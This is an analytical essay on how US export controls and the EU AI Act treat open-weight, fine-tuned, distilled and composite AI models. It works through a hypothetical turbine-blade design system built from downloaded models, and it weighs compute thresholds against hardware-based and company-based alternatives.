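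Published items face fewer controls than items classified as EAR99. They need no licence even for export to a company on the Entity List, because catch-all controls apply only to items subject to the EAR, and published items are not. Separate limits on what US persons may do still apply, so an American engineer who helps a foreign missile programme adapt an open model may need a licence for the help, though not for the model.

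The exclusion is partly practical, since a licence requirement cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It also avoids a conflict with constitutional protection of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unsettled whether it also protects model weights, which people cannot read the way programmers read code.

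Whether a release of model weights counts as published can depend on its licence terms, according to Mondaq. A developer that approves each applicant and forbids redistribution has probably not published the weights. A release that lets anyone redistribute the weights but bans certain uses is closer to publication, because it restricts how people use the weights rather than who can get them.

When a system has several parts, publishing some of them removes only those parts from the EAR. If a company combines an open language model with its own closed model, the closed model remains subject to the EAR. If the company trains the open model further on private data and doesn't publish the new weights, those weights can be subject to the EAR.

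Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian bank could therefore lawfully have published them for anyone to use. BIS defended this based on the evidence available in January 2025. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued the work that open models made possible, such as independent safety research and translation tools built by small companies. BIS said that this judgement held "for now" and that the government would keep monitoring the risks.

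### When a modified model becomes a new one

Developers often begin with a published model and train it further. A regulator then has to decide how much additional training makes the result a new model, subject to its own legal requirements.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, entry 4E091 did not cover a model derived from a published one unless the further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.) Even above that threshold, the entry covered the model only if its training reached 10²⁶ operations in total.

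The European Union faced the same question under its AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. As an indicative test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk.

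Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A company adds 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps the result closed.

- **US test.** The total is 11.8 × 10²⁵, which is above 10²⁶ and above what it takes to match the published model. A quarter of 9 × 10²⁵ is 2.25 × 10²⁵, so the higher figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ sets the allowance. The company has exceeded it, and the new weights need an export licence.
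- **EU test.** A third of the original is 3 × 10²⁵. The company has used 31%, so it does not become the provider of a new model.

Other amounts give different combinations, shown here in units of 10²⁵ operations:

| Original model | Further training | Entry 4E091 | EU one-third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | Outside, because within the allowance | 22%, not a new model |
| 9 | 2.8 | Covered | 31%, not a new model |
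| 9 | 4 | Covered | 44%, new model |
| 3 | 1.5 | Outside, because the total is below 10 | 50%, new model |

The US test applies mainly to the largest models, while the EU test measures how much a company has changed the model it started with. Each test suits its purpose. In the EU, a company that counts as a new provider mainly has to document its modification and the data it used, and this documentation is useful for small models too. An American exporter would have needed a licence, and requiring one makes sense only for models that the government wants to keep from some recipients.

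Changes made in stages can escape both tests. If three companies in turn each add 2 × 10²⁵ operations to the published model and publish the result, each starts from a newly published model and stays within the US allowance. If they pass the weights on privately instead, the further training adds up to 6 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the allowance. The EU test applies to one company's modification at a time, so each company also appears to pass it.

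The number of operations used in further training is also a poor guide to its effects. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or give it specialised skills. The allowance was meant to protect useful fine-tuning of open models, but it also protected harmful fine-tuning.

### Distillation and the direct product

Developers can also build on a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, records its answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

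The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so there is no American content to measure. Nor is the student a direct product of the teacher, because that term covers only immediate results. Using the teacher produces a set of answers, and a second process uses those answers to produce the student. In the earlier example of the pump made from American drawings, the student is more like the chemical that the pump moves than the pump itself.

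The part of the foreign direct product rule that covers factory equipment would not help much either, because it requires a major component to be outside the United States, and American teacher models often run in American data centres. BIS could write a rule that explicitly covers distilled models, as it once did for weights trained on controlled chips. But it would have to decide how many of the teacher's answers a model must be trained on before the rule applies.

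A technical note in entry 4E091 partly addressed models trained from other models. If more than 10% of a student's training operations used unpublished data from one closed teacher, the developer had to add the teacher's own training operations to the student's. Suppose a student takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its teacher took 2 × 10²⁶. If 8% of the student's training operations used the teacher's unpublished data, the student counted as 2 × 10²⁵ and was outside the entry. At 30%, it counted as at least 2.2 × 10²⁶ and was covered. If the student learned from several closed teachers, the developer added only the largest teacher's operation count.

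The note resembled the missile regime's treatment of "duplicated" parts, because it took into account what a product had been copied from as well as what it contained. It had two gaps. First, it did not control models with published weights, including student models, and Chinese developers have published many of their best models. Second, it did not count published data, so a third party could have posted the teacher model's answers online for the student's developer to use.

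### Responses in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was using intermediaries to hide where its requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic argued that this strengthened the case for chip controls, because distillation on that scale also needs advanced chips. Both companies had a commercial interest in their accusations, and outsiders cannot check their account records.

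In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a memo to federal agencies, he promised to share information with American developers and to look for ways to hold the foreign organisations accountable. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bipartisan bill under which the government would identify foreign organisations that extract technical features from closed American models and could impose sanctions on them. Developers also closed accounts and, according to Bloomberg, shared information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

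The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November does little about distillation. Its main controls apply to chips, data centres and chip designers, so they largely do not cover a company that distils a model through an ordinary customer account.

### Proving it

To enforce a rule on distilled models, officials would have to show that a particular student model was trained on a particular teacher's outputs. Account records can show who queried the teacher, if investigators can trace the queries through intermediaries, but they don't show how the answers were used. Similar writing is also weak evidence, even when the student gives the teacher's name as its own, because text generated by popular models is common online and any developer that collects web pages will pick some of it up.

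A teacher model's owner can watermark its answers by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the choice of words. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up detectable traces of the pattern. But the owner has to watermark the answers before the student is trained on them, and the student's developer can weaken the pattern by rewriting them.

The small amount of data involved is also a problem for any rule based on computing. Suppose that each of MiniMax's 13 million alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens. The total would be 26 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that a large model might be trained on. Even if the developer used them ten times over, they would account for less than 2% of the training, far below the 10% in BIS's technical note. A model can still learn a great deal from a small number of good answers if the developer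 adds them late in training, when the model already has general knowledge.

BIS could more easily add a company to the Entity List, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials would need specific facts, possibly from account records, but would not have to prove that any model is an American product. The listing would restrict what the company can buy but not the model itself, so anyone could go on using a student model whose weights were already public.

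## Applying the rules to an AI system assembled from uncontrolled models and tools

A developer who distils a model copies some of its ability, whereas the builder of a composite AI system can connect several unmodified models to each other and to ordinary software. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combined models can do things that none of them does alone. BIS's rules on chips and weights do not address such combinations, so an example best shows how the older mechanisms would apply to one.

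Suppose an engineering firm in Chile builds a system that designs turbine blades for jet engines. A customer enters the temperatures and loads the blade must survive, and the system returns a design that has passed simulated tests, which no single part of the system can do alone.

| Part | What it does | Source | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating program | Divides the job into steps and passes each to another part | The firm's programmers | Staff time |
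| General language model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Reads the specification and plans the work | Free download | Nothing |
| Coding model, 4 × 10²⁵ operations | Writes the simulator's input files | Free download | Nothing |
| Engineering model, 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Proposes blade shapes | Free download | Nothing |
| Search tool | Finds published data on materials | Online service | Small fees |
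| Simulator | Calculates heat and stress | American company | $40,000 |

The firm sells the system for $200,000. Each model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned US entry on weights. The developers published all three without restrictions, so the models are not subject to the EAR. The simulator is subject to the EAR. Suppose it needs an export licence for the customer's country.

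Governments already control some turbine-blade designs as technology. If the Chilean firm emails such a design to the customer, the transfer may need a licence, but if the customer runs the system in its own country, the system produces the design there and no design crosses a border.

| Mechanism | What it catches in the example | Fact about AI that helps or breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing subsystems | The simulator | Models have many suppliers, and a builder can replace one in minutes |
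| "Specially designed" | At most the orchestrating program | General models have countless other uses |
| Inheritance by the whole | Nothing, because no model is controlled | A builder can remove a controlled model as easily as add one |
| Percentage of content | Nothing, for most countries | Open weights have no price |
| Control through tools | Possibly the blade design | Copying a finished model needs no factory |
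| Aggregation rule | The system or nothing, depending on how officials count | Capability has no unit that adds up |
| Catch-all | The simulator, if its seller learns the purpose | Free copying leaves no seller to question |

### Rules about the parts

A list of subsystems would have to describe the three models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If officials listed the engineering model by name, the firm could switch its orchestrating program to another model. It would have to check the results but not rebuild anything. Officials could instead list models by performance, as the missile regime does with ball bearings, but published models would still be outside the EAR.

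Regulators could also list the orchestrating program, since the missile regime controls software that coordinates subsystems and the encryption rules covered interfaces for encryption modules that a customer might add. But a competent programmer can write a simple orchestrating program quickly, and the same program could coordinate models for harmless tasks such as planning holidays.

The simulator is much better suited to listing. One company owns it, sells it to known customers and can refuse to renew a subscription. So listing works best on the part that has least to do with AI, and it fails if the customer can find a good enough simulator elsewhere.

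A "specially designed" test can be applied only in relation to a listed product. Suppose Chile copied the American test and listed AI systems that design turbine blades. The catch would cover all six parts, because they are software for use with a listed product. The releases would free the language and coding models, which also go into many unlisted products. The orchestrating program would stay caught, but the firm might qualify it for the release for parts in civil production by using it in a system for designing bicycle frames. A software company can reuse a file this way in an afternoon, whereas a maker of metal brackets would need a civil customer and a production run to get the same result.

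### Inheritance and percentages

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained an inheritance rule for AI. The bill's definition of a derivative included a copy of a covered model combined with other software (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). A covered model was generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train.

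The blade system contains no such model, so it inherits no controlled status. If the firm replaced its general language model with a covered one, the combination would fall within the bill's definition, even if the blades were no better, and changing back would take it out again. The missile regime has an exception for a Category I part that nobody can separate, remove or duplicate, but an AI model stored as a file could never qualify because it can be copied. Inheritance is useful against a builder who hides a controlled model inside a larger product, but it does not cover abilities that arise from combining uncontrolled models.

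Under the de minimis calculation, the system is outside the EAR for most countries. The simulator is its only controlled American content and makes up $40,000 of its $200,000 value, or 20%. The system is still subject to the EAR for embargoed countries, where the limit is 10%. If the customer subscribes to the simulator directly, the controlled share drops to zero.

The models add nothing to the percentage because they are not subject to the EAR. If BIS decided to count them anyway, it would have to use their fair market price, and anyone can download them for free. The calculation ignores the cost of training, even though a developer may have spent tens of millions of dollars on each model. BIS could set the threshold at zero, as it has for some chips and jet-engine technology. The simulator would then bring the system under the EAR, and the firm could again respond by leaving the simulator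 out.

### Tools and computing power

The foreign direct product rule would not apply to the three models, even if their developers trained them on American chips, because BIS has removed the part that covered weights.

The blade design is a more promising target because it comes directly from using American software. The design could be subject to the EAR if the simulator were among the software that BIS specifies and the design were going to a covered country or buyer. The national security rule would also require the recipient of the simulator to have given a written promise. To enforce these rules, officials would need to know which simulator checked a particular blade, which a drawing of the blade does not show.

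The system also needs chips. Suppose it runs on one server with eight H100s. The server's TPP is 8 × 15,832, or 126,656, about 1% of the 12 million that the November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company use at a foreign data centre without a licence. The company could run 94 such servers and stay within the limit.

### Adding up the models

An aggregation rule seems to fit this problem better than the others, since it is meant for small pieces that matter together. The three models' training operations total 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the old threshold. But if the firm adds a fourth model, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, to translate its menus into Spanish, the total rises to 1.4 × 10²⁶ without any improvement in the blades. If the firm runs fifty copies of the coding model at once, officials must decide whether to count that model once or fifty times.

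The computing power of chips can be added up because each chip contributes a known number of operations, even if slow connections waste some of them. The performance of combined models is much less predictable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with groups of agents in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. Groups did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate tasks, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. The paper's formula for predicting performance explained only about 37% of the variation, but it picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

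Other experiments give equally mixed results. In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025), having one model write Python code and another correct it scored 98%, while taking the models' most common answer scored 85%. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) reports a gain of about five percentage points over the strongest single model. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested customer-service agents and found that a single agent beat a group by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where theory predicted that the group would help. Its results apply to only one group design, and changing how the customer was simulated turned a tie into a 10-point win for the group.

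A regulator could measure a particular combination of models and tools by testing it, but could not calculate the result from figures for the parts. Computer exporters, by contrast, could calculate a machine's rating from its design.

### Knowledge of the purpose

A catch-all control is right to focus on purpose, because purpose distinguishes the blade system from thousands of harmless ones. If the simulator company knows that its software will serve a forbidden military use, it needs a licence even if the software isn't on the control list.

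The buyer who was refused an unmanned aircraft had to order from several suppliers, each of whom had some chance of noticing something odd. But the Chilean firm placed no order for its models, so their developers had no stated purpose to doubt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that people can combine downloaded weights with other models, or build them into an agent with access to tools, without the developer's knowledge.

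A model is easier to control when its owner runs it for customers over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone that day. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the step unprecedented. The letter relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the restrictions on 30 June.

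The department's authority was doubtful. Export control experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the regulations do not control remote access to a model. But the episode shows how quickly a government can act when one company runs the part. A similar letter could stop the blade system within hours if one of its models ran on an American developer's servers, at least until the firm switched to a model it could download.

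The owner of a hosted model may also notice how customers use it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators had built a larger system around Anthropic's coding agent. Analysts found that most of the other tools in that system were unsophisticated and open source. If the operators had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

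### Hardware as the controllable part

Officials can do little about copied weights, so some researchers would control the chips that every model needs, which cannot be copied like files. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that computing power is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that rules based on it can align with rules on hardware. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that officials can detect large amounts of computing, that suppliers can deny it to particular users, and that few companies make the chips.

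Gomes applies this reasoning to open models. He thinks restrictions on weights would push users towards unsupervised providers. He proposes security features in chips that could prove what software is running and limit work that lacks such proof. This would partly suit a composite system, because a check in the chip does not depend on who published each model. But an approved chip could be used to design blades as easily as bicycles unless the check could tell the two tasks apart. Gomes also acknowledges that older chips without these features are a problem.

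The strongest objection to relying on hardware controls is that a dangerous system may not need special chips. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much computing online harms such as fraud and disinformation would need, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it probably infeasible to bring all such hardware under government control, but adds that limits on data-centre chips could still work if consumer machines ran the model much more slowly. Hardware controls would therefore hinder a company that wants to test a million blade designs more than one that needs to test only a few.

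### What compute thresholds miss

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training is only one source of capability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the main training-compute thresholds in Europe, Britain or the United States imposes any duty on inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. He argues that capability also comes from running a model for longer and from scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and memory. The blade system relies on scaffolding throughout.

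Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computing at inference can usually replace about 100 times more training. If that held for the coding model, long runs could make it perform like a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations. They want regulators to count inference, and to allow for the training compute a developer saves, up to a factor of ten, by building a model from an earlier one. If the engineering model was built that way, a regulator applying the full factor of ten would treat its 3 × 10²⁵ operations as 3 × 10²⁶ and put it above the threshold. They leave scaffolding to later research.

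Inference computing would be a difficult basis for an export control because an officer cannot know how long a future customer will let a model run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also notes that many techniques reach a plateau, so an older model given 100,000 times more inference computing might be unable to use most of it. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models trained to benefit from long runs. All three models in the blade system exceed that figure, so the threshold could cover each of them whether or not anyone combined them. It would cover more models but would not measure the effect of combining them.

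The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only select models for closer review. Ansari accepts this, calling them a useful but insufficient pre-screen. He rates 20 alternatives, all ways of monitoring or restricting inference, and finds that major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. But none is adequate against a determined government that runs the models itself, and they are much less effective when people run open models on their own machines.

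The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks. This would avoid the false precision of an operation count. But if a developer becomes regulated only when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the largest AI developers instead of individual models, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It points out that powerful systems already combine several models with other software, and that hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model. It also describes a company that has one capable model without dangerous knowledge and a weaker model with it. Each model might pass its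 own review, but the risk would come from the company using them together.

If a rule applies to the company, regulators don't have to decide when a modified or combined model counts as new. The company could report major new abilities at regular intervals, and report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase risk substantially, such as building an existing model into a new system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where the safety of a product depends on how the firm behaves afterwards. A developer might divide its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but the law already has tests for companies under common control, and only a few firms would be near the threshold.

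The Chilean firm is far outside this scheme. If it spends $2 million a year, that is 0.2% of the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition also covers only work intended to develop or train advanced models, and the firm trains none. They concede that company rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to systems well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those systems. Their argument is strongest for a large developer that owns all the parts and has staff who can test them together.

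### Testing the assembled system

Another approach is to test the combination itself. Jones and colleagues recommend that safety testers look beyond single models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers placing duties on companies that modify or scaffold somebody else's model, as the Chilean firm does. It suggests that such companies could have to test the result for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Testing the combination would address the task directly, and the firm has all six parts in one place, unlike the suppliers of the refused aircraft buyer.

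The number of possible systems is the main difficulty. If 20 open models could fill each of the three model roles, there would be 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, combinations even with the same tools. A certificate for one combination would be of little use after the firm replaced a model. Regulators could require a new test only after a major change, but they would then have to define "major," which is the kind of problem Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid.

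Williams and colleagues add that downstream companies may not know enough about the underlying model to find its risks, and that its original developer cannot foresee every use. They therefore prefer to start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and to regulate downstream companies directly only where serious risks remain. This is sensible for most businesses, but it offers little protection against a builder who intends harm and would not volunteer for a test.

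### What a broad component rule would cost

If a government controlled every program that coordinates AI models, every model used in such a system and every tool the programs or models can call, the controls would cover both the blade system and a travel agent's booking assistant. A small company that updated six parts every month and sold to 20 countries could face 1,440 classification checks a year (6 × 12 × 20).

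Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar problem with a Texas bill on the use of AI in important decisions. Its wording was so broad that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write a risk assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

Companies would also have a reason to design their products without the regulated parts, as satellite makers did with listed American components. A model can be easier to replace than a valve that engineers have to test for space. The June 2026 letter gave foreign customers another reason to switch, because businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski now advise smaller countries to keep open models as a hedge and to run some AI on infrastructure they control. Many of those open models come from Chinese companies.

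Switching can mean accepting a weaker system. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability rather than what ordinary customers receive. A gap of that size would keep some customers with American suppliers despite the paperwork. For tasks that an open model handles well, American suppliers would lose sales under a broad rule, and customers could still do the tasks.

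Controls would hinder some research. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes restricting the most capable open weights, but it lists independent auditing, reproducible research and adaptation to neglected languages among the benefits of open models. To test how models behave together, researchers also need to exchange the combinations that a broad rule would cover.

If the rule kept the existing exclusion for published material, most academic work would be exempt. But a small company could also avoid classifying its orchestrating program by posting the code online, which would make the program available to more people than a licensed sale would. Removing the exclusion would prevent this, but it would also require licences for code that accompanies scientific papers, and courts might treat that code as protected speech.
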